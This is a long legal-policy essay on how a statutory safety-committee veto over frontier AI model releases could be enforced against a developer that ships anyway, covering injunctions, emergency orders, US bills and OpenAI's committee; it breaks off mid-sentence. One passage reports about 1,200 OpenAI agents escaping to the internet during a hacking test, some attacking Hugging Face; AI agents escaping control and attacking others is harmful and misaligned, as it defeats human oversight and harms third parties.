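# Enforcing a statutory veto on AI model releases after the developer ships anyway

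## What does it mean to release a model over a veto?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The few companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready for the public. A legislature could require every frontier developer to have a safety committee, independent of management, that reviews models before release. It could also give the committee a release veto, which is a legally binding decision that the developer may not release a given model. A developer that releases the model while the veto is in force makes a defiant release.

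The answer depends largely on how the developer releases the model. A trained model consists of its weights, which *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) describes as numerical values that influence how an AI system performs. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it, for instance by training away its safeguards. A developer can release a hosted model, keeping the weights on its own or its partners' servers and letting users send requests through an app or an API (a programming interface that connects other software to the model). Users then receive answers but not the weights. Alternatively, the developer can release a model with published weights, which are posted online for anyone to download and copy.

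Withdrawing a model means no longer supplying it. For a hosted model, that is almost all the developer has to do, because users hold no copy. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from every user in June 2026 after a US export-control directive, as law professor Oren Perez recounts at the start of *The Law of Stop* (2026). Published weights would also need a recall, which means retrieving or disabling the copies other people already have, and nobody can do that once strangers have saved the files.

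As of early October 2026, no legislature appears to have given a safety committee a statutory veto over model releases. The best available evidence is a survey by Perez, dated 4 October, of forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. He found binding requirements about stopping AI systems in only seven. Because he counted stopping requirements in general, not committee vetoes specifically, his survey supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it. He is more definite about the United States, where he reports that Congress has enacted no regime for stopping AI systems, state AI statutes impose duties to report, assess or disclose, and an executive order of June 2026 expressly declines to authorize mandatory government clearance of new models. The AI Kill Switch Act, which reached Congress in July 2026, was still a bill when he wrote.

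### The nearest real arrangement

OpenAI has a committee with something close to a veto over releases, though no statute created it. In September 2024 the company made its Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight committee of the board. Its chair was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and its other members were Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo, retired US Army general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee that year. Under OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, but it was to exercise that oversight "along with the full board".

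The power became firmer a year later, in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California each let OpenAI restructure in return for a set of commitments. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission written into its charter. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the Delaware commitments. The committee stays with the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. It can require the company to reduce a risk, up to and including halting the release of a model, even where the applicable risk thresholds would allow the release, so it does not have to show that the company broke its own rules. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders.

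For some time, outsiders could not tell whether the committee had ever used this power. When O'Brien asked in the autumn of 2025, Kolter declined to answer, citing the confidentiality of the committee's proceedings. He answered under oath in May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers from two advocacy groups, quotes his testimony that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Kolter also testified that the committee had asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions, that these requests had also caused delays, and that the committee had met no pushback.

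The testimony is decent evidence that a committee inside a frontier developer can slow a release. Management went along both times, so the testimony doesn't show what happens when management defies the committee. Kolter also spoke of requests, not orders. Outsiders could tell whether management was free to decline only if it refused, and no refusal is on the public record.

Much else about the committee is unknown. Not For Private Gain says that OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, when, or why. The company also has not published the contract language that sets out the committee's approval right, or explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders cannot tell how far the right extends. It is also unclear whether the right would survive a stock market listing. The group found no public sign that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing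 the company, which matters because the committee's members are part-time directors. These observations come from critics who opposed the restructuring, but OpenAI could settle most of them by publishing the relevant documents.

When OpenAI holds a model back, it can be hard to tell whose decision it was. In late September 2026 the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the decision after its researchers voiced concerns, and does not mention the committee. Without further evidence, the delay counts as the company's own decision rather than a veto.

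The committee's independence is partial. In late 2025 it had four members, and all except Kolter also sat on the board of the company whose releases they reviewed. In *our structure*, OpenAI defends the overlap between the two boards as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The agreements required a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026. Early that September, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not named one. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His appointment appears to meet the requirement, since he will attend the company's board only as a non-voting observer. He also joins the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge AI developers by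 behavior and results that outsiders can verify, but the committee has so far given outsiders very little of either to check.

All of this rests on contract. The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI wanted their consent to a restructuring, and they obtained promises, including one that the nonprofit would hold a contractual right of approval over the company's actions. No law requires OpenAI, or anyone else, to have such a committee. If the company released a model that the committee had halted, the natural party to enforce the right would be the nonprofit, which can also replace the company's directors at any time. But nearly all of the nonprofit's directors are also the company's directors, so they would have to sue the company they direct or remove themselves from its board. An attorney general could object that OpenAI had broken its commitments, and the Delaware attorney general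 would have some standing to complain because she represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. But neither she nor the committee would have a statute that makes the release itself an offense and attaches a penalty to it. California's frontier AI law does penalize a developer that breaks its own published safety framework, but that is a different violation. A contract of this kind also binds only the company that signed it.

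The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, covers more companies but gives its committees less power. It sets out four layers of control: technical controls inside the company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee is to oversee the controls, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and "ensure any issues identified are remediated". The text does not mention a power to hold a release, though one could read it into that last phrase. The accord is also not binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes it as a voluntary framework and not a new law,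 and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". As far as the accord goes, a signatory that overrode its own committee would break only a public promise. The signatories do allow that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops, which could be a starting point for a statutory committee.

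### Open defiance and its quieter forms

In the simplest case, the developer announces the vetoed model under its own name and makes it available to everyone. Nobody then disputes what happened, only whether the veto was valid. A developer with good lawyers might prefer a release that it can argue doesn't violate the veto.

The developer could relabel the model. With a little further training and a new name, it could claim that the veto concerned another model, because the weights would differ from the ones the committee reviewed. Names already identify models only loosely. Perez explains that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with classifiers added to divert requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic was open about this. But if a committee had vetoed "Mythos 5" by name a week earlier, there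 would have been a real dispute over whether the veto covered Fable 5. The developer would have had a plausible case, because added safeguards may be exactly what a committee wanted. A veto therefore has to identify the model by its weights and cover whatever the developer derives from them, to prevent relabelling, and the committee needs a way to clear altered versions so that the law doesn't block repairs.

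A developer can give some people access to a model without opening it to the public. Anthropic never opened Mythos 5 itself to the public. By Perez's account, a joint program with the government supplied it to a limited set of organizations that defend networks or provide infrastructure. If a developer gives a vetoed model to fifty paying customers and calls it a trial, has it released the model? A statute could count access for anyone outside the company as release, which is easy to apply but would also cover the outside experts who test models for safety. Exempting testers fixes this, but the developer could then try to classify its customers as testers.

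A developer could also release the model through a partner. It might give the weights to a cloud company that sells access under its own brand, or to a foreign affiliate that publishes them. If the veto binds only the developer, the partner can say it hasn't violated the veto. Because the partner has its own copy, an order against the developer alone leaves the model available.

A model can also do harm without being released. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) got out to the open internet during an internal test of hacking ability. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A release veto would not have applied, because OpenAI was testing the models and not supplying them to anyone. Not For Private Gain notes that one of OpenAI's two safety frameworks covers models used inside the company, while the other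 largely covers models deployed outside it. A legislature drafting a veto would also have to decide whether to cover internal use.

### What a remedy is for

People who argue about enforcement often misunderstand each other because they want different things from it. A remedy for defiant release can serve four purposes: stopping the release, undoing it, punishing it, and deterring the next one.

To stop a release, someone has to act after the veto but before the model goes out. The usual tool is an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Judges can punish disobedience of the order, called contempt, with fines or jail. Undoing a release means restoring the situation that existed before it, which is never fully possible, even with a hosted model. Withdrawing the model ends access, but it does not retrieve the answers users already have, which may include working attack code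 or text that a rival has saved to train its own model. Punishment comes after the release and does not require the model to be recoverable. It can fall on the company, as a civil penalty (a fine payable to the state without a criminal conviction), or on individuals, through prosecution or an order barring them from running companies. Deterrence, if it works, influences executives beforehand through the consequences they expect, so it is the only one of the four that can prevent a release without anyone having to act quickly.

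A remedy that does one of these jobs well may be useless for another. A large fine, for example, can punish a company while its model stays online. The jobs can also conflict. If the law fixes the whole penalty at release, a developer that has already shipped saves nothing by withdrawing the model quickly. A penalty that grows each day gives it a reason to stop, but that reason disappears once the weights are public, because stopping no longer achieves much.

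### Two cases

A hypothetical developer has yearly revenue of $40 billion, or about $110 million a day. A statute requires it to have a safety committee, which reviews the company's new model and vetoes its release. The executives know about the veto and understand it, but they think that the committee is wrong and that a competitor is about to launch, so they release the model the next morning. The release itself is the wrong, even though nobody has shown at that point that the model has hurt anyone.

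In case H, the developer ships a hosted model. It opens access through its app and API, customers start paying, and within days some of them have built products on the model. The weights stay on servers the developer controls, and the developer chooses each day to keep the model running, so an order that arrives in the second week can still stop the service.

In case W, on the same morning and despite the same veto, the developer posts the weights of the same model on a public download site, and people in many countries copy them. The developer can take down its posting that afternoon, but the copies people have already saved will keep working.

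## How fast can a court or agency order the release stopped?

An agency that can issue a stop order itself could serve one within hours of the release. If it has to ask a judge first, getting the order within a day or two would be quick. If the statute doesn't say who may enforce the veto, the parties could spend weeks arguing about that before any judge considers the release itself.

Before anyone can ask for an order, the committee has to find out about the release, which is easy if the developer announces it and harder if the developer quietly gives the model to selected customers. The committee then has to show that its veto was in force and that the released model is the one it vetoed. In case W, anyone can compare the published files with the ones the committee reviewed. In case H, outsiders see only the model's answers, so the enforcer may need the developer's records to prove the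 match.

### Who may ask for the order

The committee whose decision management ignored probably can't sue in its own name unless a statute allows it, because a committee inside a company is not usually a separate legal person. The company's lawyers also take instructions from the managers the committee would be suing. For the committee to bring a case, the legislature would have to give it a right to sue, outside lawyers and the money to pay them.

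Shareholders can sometimes sue on a company's behalf when its directors won't. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, they must first ask the board to bring the case or persuade a judge that asking would be pointless, and that argument can take months. Many shareholders might not want to sue, because a successful launch makes their shares more valuable.

People the model might injure may be unable to get a federal court to hear them on the day of the release, because they must show that they have suffered a concrete injury or face an imminent one. Perez sees a similar weakness in private lawsuits over digital harms. Such suits depend on a claimant who recognizes the injury and can afford to go to court, and copies may spread faster than anyone can obtain an order.

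A regulator has only the powers a legislature has given it, but a state attorney general often has broader authority. California's, for example, can ask a court to stop any unlawful business practice. If a California statute made it unlawful to release a vetoed model, the attorney general might be able to get an injunction even if the statute never mentioned injunctions. The developer would reply that the legislature left them out on purpose, and that dispute would delay an order when speed matters most. The statute would avoid this by naming the official who may sue and the court that hears the case.

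If several officials may sue, the statute also has to coordinate their suits. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of frontier developers, has a workable model in its part on outside verification. A state attorney general who sues must notify the US Attorney General beforehand, or at the time of filing if there is no time to wait. The US Attorney General may join the case, and a state may not open a new case over violations already covered by a federal suit.

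### What a judge has to find

The enforcer would first ask for a temporary restraining order, a short injunction that halts the release until the judge can hear both sides. Under the federal rules, a judge can issue one without hearing from the developer if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable injury, but that order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it or the developer agrees to extend it. The enforcer would then seek a preliminary injunction, which requires notice to the developer and normally a hearing. It can last until the court decides the case, often a year or more later.

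The test for a preliminary injunction comes from *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), in which environmental groups tried to limit the US Navy's sonar training because of the harm it could do to whales and other marine mammals. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show four things:

1. It is likely to win the case.
2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
3. The balance of hardship between the parties favors the order.
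4. The order is in the public interest.

Perez notes that the Court rejected a "possibility" of irreparable harm as too lenient a standard. Judges apply much the same test before issuing a temporary restraining order.

The enforcer has a strong case on the first requirement, because the developer released the model while the veto was in force and so broke the law unless the veto itself is invalid. The second requirement is much harder. In case H nobody has shown that the model has hurt anyone, and the enforcer would have to convince a judge that serious harm is likely, not just possible, in the weeks before trial. It would have to present the committee's technical evidence again, to a judge with less expertise than the committee, while the developer's own scientists argued the other side. The judge would then be assessing the model's dangers afresh, with the veto as little more than one piece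 of evidence.

In Case W, the argument for an injunction is strongest just before the upload, because publishing weights is about as irreparable as an act can be. Once strangers have the files, the developer can say that the harm has already happened and that an order would prevent very little. The enforcer can still ask the judge to stop further posting, but the argument gets weaker with every download.

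A private plaintiff seeking an injunction normally has to post security to cover the developer's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. The hypothetical developer takes in $110 million a day, so a committee or an injured user could be unable to afford security for even a small part of a few weeks' revenue. The federal government is exempt from this requirement, which is another reason to have a public official bring the case.

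A legislature can make an injunction easier to get, but it has to do so clearly. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must apply the ordinary four-factor test when the National Labor Relations Board asks for an injunction, because Congress had not clearly said otherwise. The FRONTIER Act is explicit. If the US Attorney General shows that a person has violated one of the bill's emergency orders, or is about to, the court "shall issue" an order requiring compliance, and the government doesn't have to show irreparable harm. The developer also can't contest a final order's validity in that proceeding.

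A veto statute could copy this rule. The judge would then decide only whether a veto existed and whether the developer released the model it covered, which could be done in an afternoon. The developer could dispute the veto in a separate case, with the model offline in the meantime. An injunction still wouldn't be automatic, because judges guard their discretion over injunctions. In *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944), the Supreme Court held that judges could still refuse an injunction under a wartime price-control law providing that one "shall be granted." An express waiver of the harm requirement is stronger wording than that, but a developer's lawyers would cite the case.

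### Orders that don't wait for a judge

The court route can be slow by design. Under US workplace safety law, an inspector who finds workers in imminent danger can't close the site. By Perez's account, the inspector may only inform the employer and employees and recommend action to the Secretary of Labor, who must then petition a federal district court. The employer doesn't have to stop until the inspector, the Secretary and a judge all agree.

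Under Section 303 of the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can sue to stop a polluter immediately in an emergency. If a lawsuit isn't practicable, the regulator can issue an administrative stop order, which takes effect when issued and lasts up to 60 days. A court reviews the order afterward, if at all.

Aviation regulators can issue a stop order immediately. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March, the European regulator and others followed on 12 March, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency order on 13 March. The order took effect at once for every 737 MAX flown by US operators or in US airspace, except that planes already in the air could finish their flights. The FAA acted on preliminary evidence, before investigators had found the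 cause. It lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed.

The FAA already had the power to act, and spent the three days between the crash and its order deciding whether to use it. An agency enforcing a release veto wouldn't need days to evaluate the danger, because the committee would already have studied the model and judged it. The agency would only have to confirm the breach and serve the order. Developers can also comply quickly. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to take Claude Fable 5 down after the export-control directive of June 2026.

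A fast order makes the developer lose revenue before anyone independent has heard its side. If the veto was mistaken, or the agency has the wrong model, a competitor may have taken the developer's customers by the time a court says so. It is therefore reasonable to limit the order to a few weeks and guarantee a fast hearing. But the hearing should come after the order, because a developer that can keep the model online in the meantime has an incentive to delay the hearing.

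### What the order has to name

An agency's halt can fail in court, and a court order can be easy to get around. *Hornbeck v. Salazar* is an example of both. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Companies that depended on the drilling sued, and a federal district judge blocked the suspension. According to Perez, the judge called it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" and faulted the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed.

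A release veto should survive this objection better than the drilling moratorium did, because the veto applies to one model, which a committee has examined and can give specific reasons for blocking. A law that froze every model above a certain size after one bad release would be much more like the moratorium.

The department then withdrew its suspension and issued a new one with the same effect. The district judge held the department in contempt and awarded more than $500,000 in fees. In 2013 the court of appeals reversed, holding that the injunction covered only the suspension it named. The department had therefore not disobeyed the order by replacing that suspension, even though drilling was still suspended.

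In that case a government agency evaded the order, but a developer that relabels its model could use the same argument. If a judge orders the developer to stop offering "Model 5" and it puts a slightly retrained "Model 5.1" online, it can cite *Hornbeck* to argue that the order doesn't cover the new version. The state could get a second order, but the developer could then release Model 5.2. In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide, in a dispute between Apple and Epic Games, whether a party can be in contempt for conduct that violates an injunction's spirit but that its text doesn't address. Until the Court rules, it is safest for the order, like the veto, to cover derivatives expressly.

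The FRONTIER Act has the most complete drafting on what an order covers. Unless the order provides otherwise, it applies to any model made by modifying the named model's weights, including by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data), compression or merging with another model. It also applies to later models trained in substantial part on the named model's outputs. Without that second rule, a developer could avoid the order by using the vetoed model's outputs to train a new model with entirely different weights. The order binds the developer's affiliates and successors, plus anyone who knows about the order and helps the developer evade it. That would include a partner selling access under another brand, at least once it has received notice.

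Under the June 2024 version of California's SB 1047, a bill titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a fine-tuned model stopped counting as a derivative if the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the computing power of the original training. Such a limit is sensible because at some point the new model really is a different one. But a fixed percentage also tells a developer facing an order how much fine-tuning it would take to avoid it, and a rich company might well use the extra computing power to escape a veto on a valuable model.

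### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Courts and agencies rarely stop AI systems today. The best available count comes from Perez, who took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms involving AI. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify each incident independently under written instructions fixed in advance. He then discarded the incidents in which AI was only incidental, which left 1,213. In 972 of those, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm.

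Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing its own product. Agencies or other executive authorities ordered 58, courts ordered 41, platforms or cloud providers imposed 34, and automatic cutoffs inside the system made up the other 32. Courts and agencies together stopped the system in about 8 percent of all incidents. A defiant release rules out the most common kind of stop because the developer has already decided not to withdraw the product.

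He also found that in 340 of the 972 cases where nobody stopped the system, someone could have. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but a necessary element was missing. In 506 of those, the missing element was legal or institutional authority rather than technology. But technology was missing for 30 of the 35 agentic systems in that group, such as self-driving cars and robots.

These figures support giving somebody clear authority, but they are weaker evidence than they look. A catalog of harms will contain few of the cases in which a quick stop prevented the harm. Perez's rules also exclude withdrawals that came after the harm was complete. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 percent of cases, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 percent. The large legal share depends heavily on his decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as a gap in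 the law. When he rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five. More importantly for a release veto, the study doesn't measure how quickly courts or agencies acted, and it wasn't designed to look at developers that defied a prohibition.

The rate is low partly because there is little legislation. Perez's survey lists seven instruments with binding stop requirements: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean statutes and Vietnam's AI law. Most of these requirements apply only when there is an incident, a danger or unlawful content. Vietnam's apply after a serious incident, and one of the Korean statutes lets an agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life. California's act requires a provider to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours if the customer has altered the system so that it can't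 mark its output as AI-generated. Only Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets a public authority order the withdrawal of a general-purpose model itself.

Korea's newer statute, the Framework Act on AI, comes closest to the structure a veto needs. The science minister can order a company to stop violating its safety duties and need not prove that harm is coming. But the minister can use this power only after an investigation, which takes time. Perez's count of seven out of forty somewhat understates what courts can do, because it also leaves out general enforcement remedies, such as an attorney general's ordinary power to seek injunctions, and laws for particular industries, such as vehicle codes.

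### Halting powers in US laws and bills

None of the main US laws and proposals would make breaching a committee's veto enough to halt a model, though some come closer than others.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to build in the ability to shut a model down fully and to state in advance when they would use it. In the final text, according to Perez, a full shutdown covered the training run, the model and every derivative the developer controlled, and the developer had to consider whether shutting down would disrupt critical infrastructure. But the bill gave no agency the power to trigger a shutdown. In the June 2024 version, the state's attorney general would have enforced the duties by suing for civil penalties. A developer could have met the shutdown requirement and still ignored its safety committee.

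**The RAISE Act.** The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closest. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm (roughly a hundred deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage), and it let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. A committee's veto would have been strong evidence, but the attorney general would still have had to prove the risk to a judge. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, which replaced the text in March 2026. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report critical safety incidents and sets civil penalties for failing to report, but Perez finds no authority in it to interrupt a model.

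The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use by emergency order on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve help with a weapon, certain serious acts without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

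The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and it takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too immediate. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The Secretary bears the burden of showing adequate evidence. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on a new finding.

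Except on constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. After that, only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., can hear the challenge, and the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The developer could therefore spend more than a month offline before a judge considered whether the Secretary had enough evidence. That is hard on a developer with a good case, but it prevents a judge from blocking the order in the first week on grounds like those in *Hornbeck*.

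A veto could help the Secretary act sooner, because the committee's file would contain most of the material needed for a preliminary determination. But the Secretary "may" issue an order and is not required to. If the committee vetoed a model for a lesser danger, such as a risk of smaller cyberattacks, the Secretary would have no power to enforce the veto.

The bill could obstruct a separate veto law. Its emergency section would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that section. A later federal veto statute would need that reference. The bill would also block states from imposing several kinds of new duties on AI developers, including a duty to obtain outside approval before release. Whether this covers a state law on safety committees might depend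 on whether a committee inside the company counts as "a person other than its developer", a phrase the drafters probably wrote without statutory committees in mind.

Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the trigger as a "covered incident", which includes a loss of control and certain unintended harmful conduct.

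Defying an order under the bill could cost a developer up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Developers would have to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off access, block a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. Perez says the bill is the only proposal he examined that would require the developer to preserve the weights and operating data when it stops the model. An investigator could later use the weights to check whether "Model 5.1" was really Model 5. As with other agency orders, a developer could ordinarily seek federal court review under the Administrative Procedure Act, unless Congress provided a different route. In case H, however, no incident has occurred by the first morning, so the Secretary would have to wait for one before issuing an order.

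In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the Commerce Department would be the only part of the government that could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The trigger would be an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its creator's control. An outside evaluator that found such a threat would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

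The draft has nearly the same trigger as the FRONTIER Act but requires a judge to rule before the order is issued instead of afterward. That protects developers better against a careless or political shutdown, a real concern after the government's abrupt directive against Anthropic's own models four months earlier, but it protects the public less in an emergency. If an evaluator took the full 72 hours to report and the judge took two more days, a hosted model would have been available for five days. A company that the law would regulate wrote the draft, and the high threshold is in its interest, though the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act are about as high. A veto alone would not meet the threshold for an order under either.

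Any federal proposal that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and a sponsor will have to reintroduce it in the next one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described the FRONTIER Act as still under revision as of 1 December 2026. Citing Politico, it reported that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one, which would leave more room for a state veto law. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so some form of the bill has a decent chance of returning. H.R. 9917 had gone to a House subcommittee, and Anthropic's text was still a draft.

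### The two cases, hour by hour

The times below assume a statute that makes releasing a vetoed model unlawful, names an enforcer and removes the need to prove irreparable harm. They are estimates, since nobody has enforced such a statute.

| Hours after release | Case H: hosted model | Case W: published weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Customers get access | Strangers begin saving the files |
| 2 | The committee confirms the breach and alerts the enforcer | The committee does the same, but copies already exist in several countries |
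| 4 | An agency with its own power serves a stop order | The agency serves the developer and the download site |
| 6 | The developer has to have closed access | The original posting is gone and the saved copies still work |
| 24–48 | If the agency has no such power, a judge issues a temporary restraining order | The judge can forbid new postings by the developer |
| 336 (14 days) | A restraining order issued without a hearing expires unless extended, so the judge needs to have ruled on a preliminary injunction | The same deadline applies, with little left to stop |

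If the developer obeys, an administrative order in case H ends public access up to two days sooner than a court order would. Those days could matter a great deal if the model is good at finding security flaws, because attackers would use the extra time and could keep what they found. Without a named enforcer or a waiver of the harm requirement, the 24 to 48 hours in the table could easily become several weeks.

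In case W, the faster order helps very little. By hour 6 there may be thousands of copies, and even an order at hour 1 would probably come after the first complete downloads. An order can stop this kind of release only if a judge or agency issues it before the upload.

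## Can the developer defend itself by attacking the veto?

In both cases the developer released the model openly, so it can't deny the breach. Its lawyers would attack the veto. They could argue that the committee misjudged the risk, that the veto violates freedom of speech, that a private committee cannot legally hold this power, or that rivals were about to release something just as dangerous. Good drafting can deal with most of these arguments. The free-speech argument is the hardest to draft around, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether releasing a model counts as speech.

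A developer can usually raise all of these arguments when the state sues if it has breached only the veto, but it usually can't if it has also disobeyed a judge's order to stop.

### A mistaken veto

Suppose the committee blocks a model because tests suggest it could help an amateur make a pathogen, but better tests later show that it adds nothing to what a search engine provides. The developer would then face a penalty for releasing a safe product. Such mistakes will happen because tests for dangerous capabilities are immature and committee members will expect more blame for a disaster than for a needless delay.

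A legislature could make the breach itself the offense. The court would then not review the committee's judgment of the risk, and a developer that disagreed with that judgment would have to appeal before releasing the model. The FRONTIER Act treats its final emergency orders roughly this way. Alternatively, the legislature could let the court re-examine the risk after the breach, as the June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act would have done.

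Re-examination is fairer to a developer that was right, but it weakens the veto before any case reaches court. Executives who think they have a 40 percent chance of persuading a judge will discount the expected penalty by 40 percent, and they can release the model before they have to argue their case. By then, the evidence will probably have shifted in their favor. If the committee put the chance of a catastrophe in the first year at 5 percent, and that estimate was correct, 19 out of 20 such models would cause no catastrophe that year. A judge who saw a year without a catastrophe could easily conclude that the committee had overreacted.

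If releasing a model despite a veto is itself the offense, a bad veto keeps a useful model off the market until an appeal succeeds, and a developer that ships anyway is penalized even if it was right about the risk. This rule is defensible only if the appeal takes weeks and the people hearing it can examine the evidence and lift the veto. A two-year appeal would be close to useless, because the model could be obsolete within a year.

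The best US precedent for limiting the developer to an appeal is *Yakus v. United States* (1944). Albert Yakus sold beef above the maximum price under the same wartime law that the Supreme Court considered in *Hecht Co. v. Bowles*. The law required sellers to challenge a price regulation through a separate procedure, which ended in a special appeals court. Yakus hadn't used it, and the Supreme Court held that he could not argue at his criminal trial that the regulation was invalid. The Court relied on the fact that he had been free to use that procedure. A developer would argue that the ruling also depended on the country being at war.

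Congress would have to be explicit to get the same result today. According to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, the Supreme Court held in June 2025 that trial judges in civil enforcement cases must decide for themselves what a statute means, while giving the agency's reading appropriate respect. Mondaq notes that this applies even where a statute gives the appeals courts "exclusive jurisdiction" over challenges brought before enforcement. The ruling concerns how judges interpret statutes, but that overlaps with judging a model's dangers when a statute tells a committee to block any model with an "unreasonable" risk. The Court left Congress free to expressly bar challenges in enforcement cases, as it has in some environmental statutes, so a veto law should state that a developer can't contest the veto in such a case.

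A compromise would let the enforcement court check a few things that don't require it to repeat the committee's work, such as whether the statute covered the model, whether the committee had the required members, and whether any of them had a conflict of interest. The judge could also consider a proven mistake by the committee about the risk when setting the penalty, but not when deciding whether the developer broke the law. This wouldn't be enough for a criminal prosecution, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987) that an administrative decision can't play a critical part in a conviction unless the defendant had some meaningful chance to have a court review it.

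### The veto as censorship

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech from government abridgment, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech in advance rather than punish it afterwards. A release veto has the same form. When the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, the Supreme Court refused. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he couldn't say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. A safety committee could almost never meet that standard, because it estimates the probability of harms that other people would cause.

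Judges have rarely found the standard met. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) discusses the best-known exception, *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine from printing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published a letter with similar information, so no higher court ruled on the order. An injunction in case W could also fail if someone else published similar material.

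But the standard matters only if the developer is speaking when it releases a model. The argument that it is comes from three appeals court cases about computer code:

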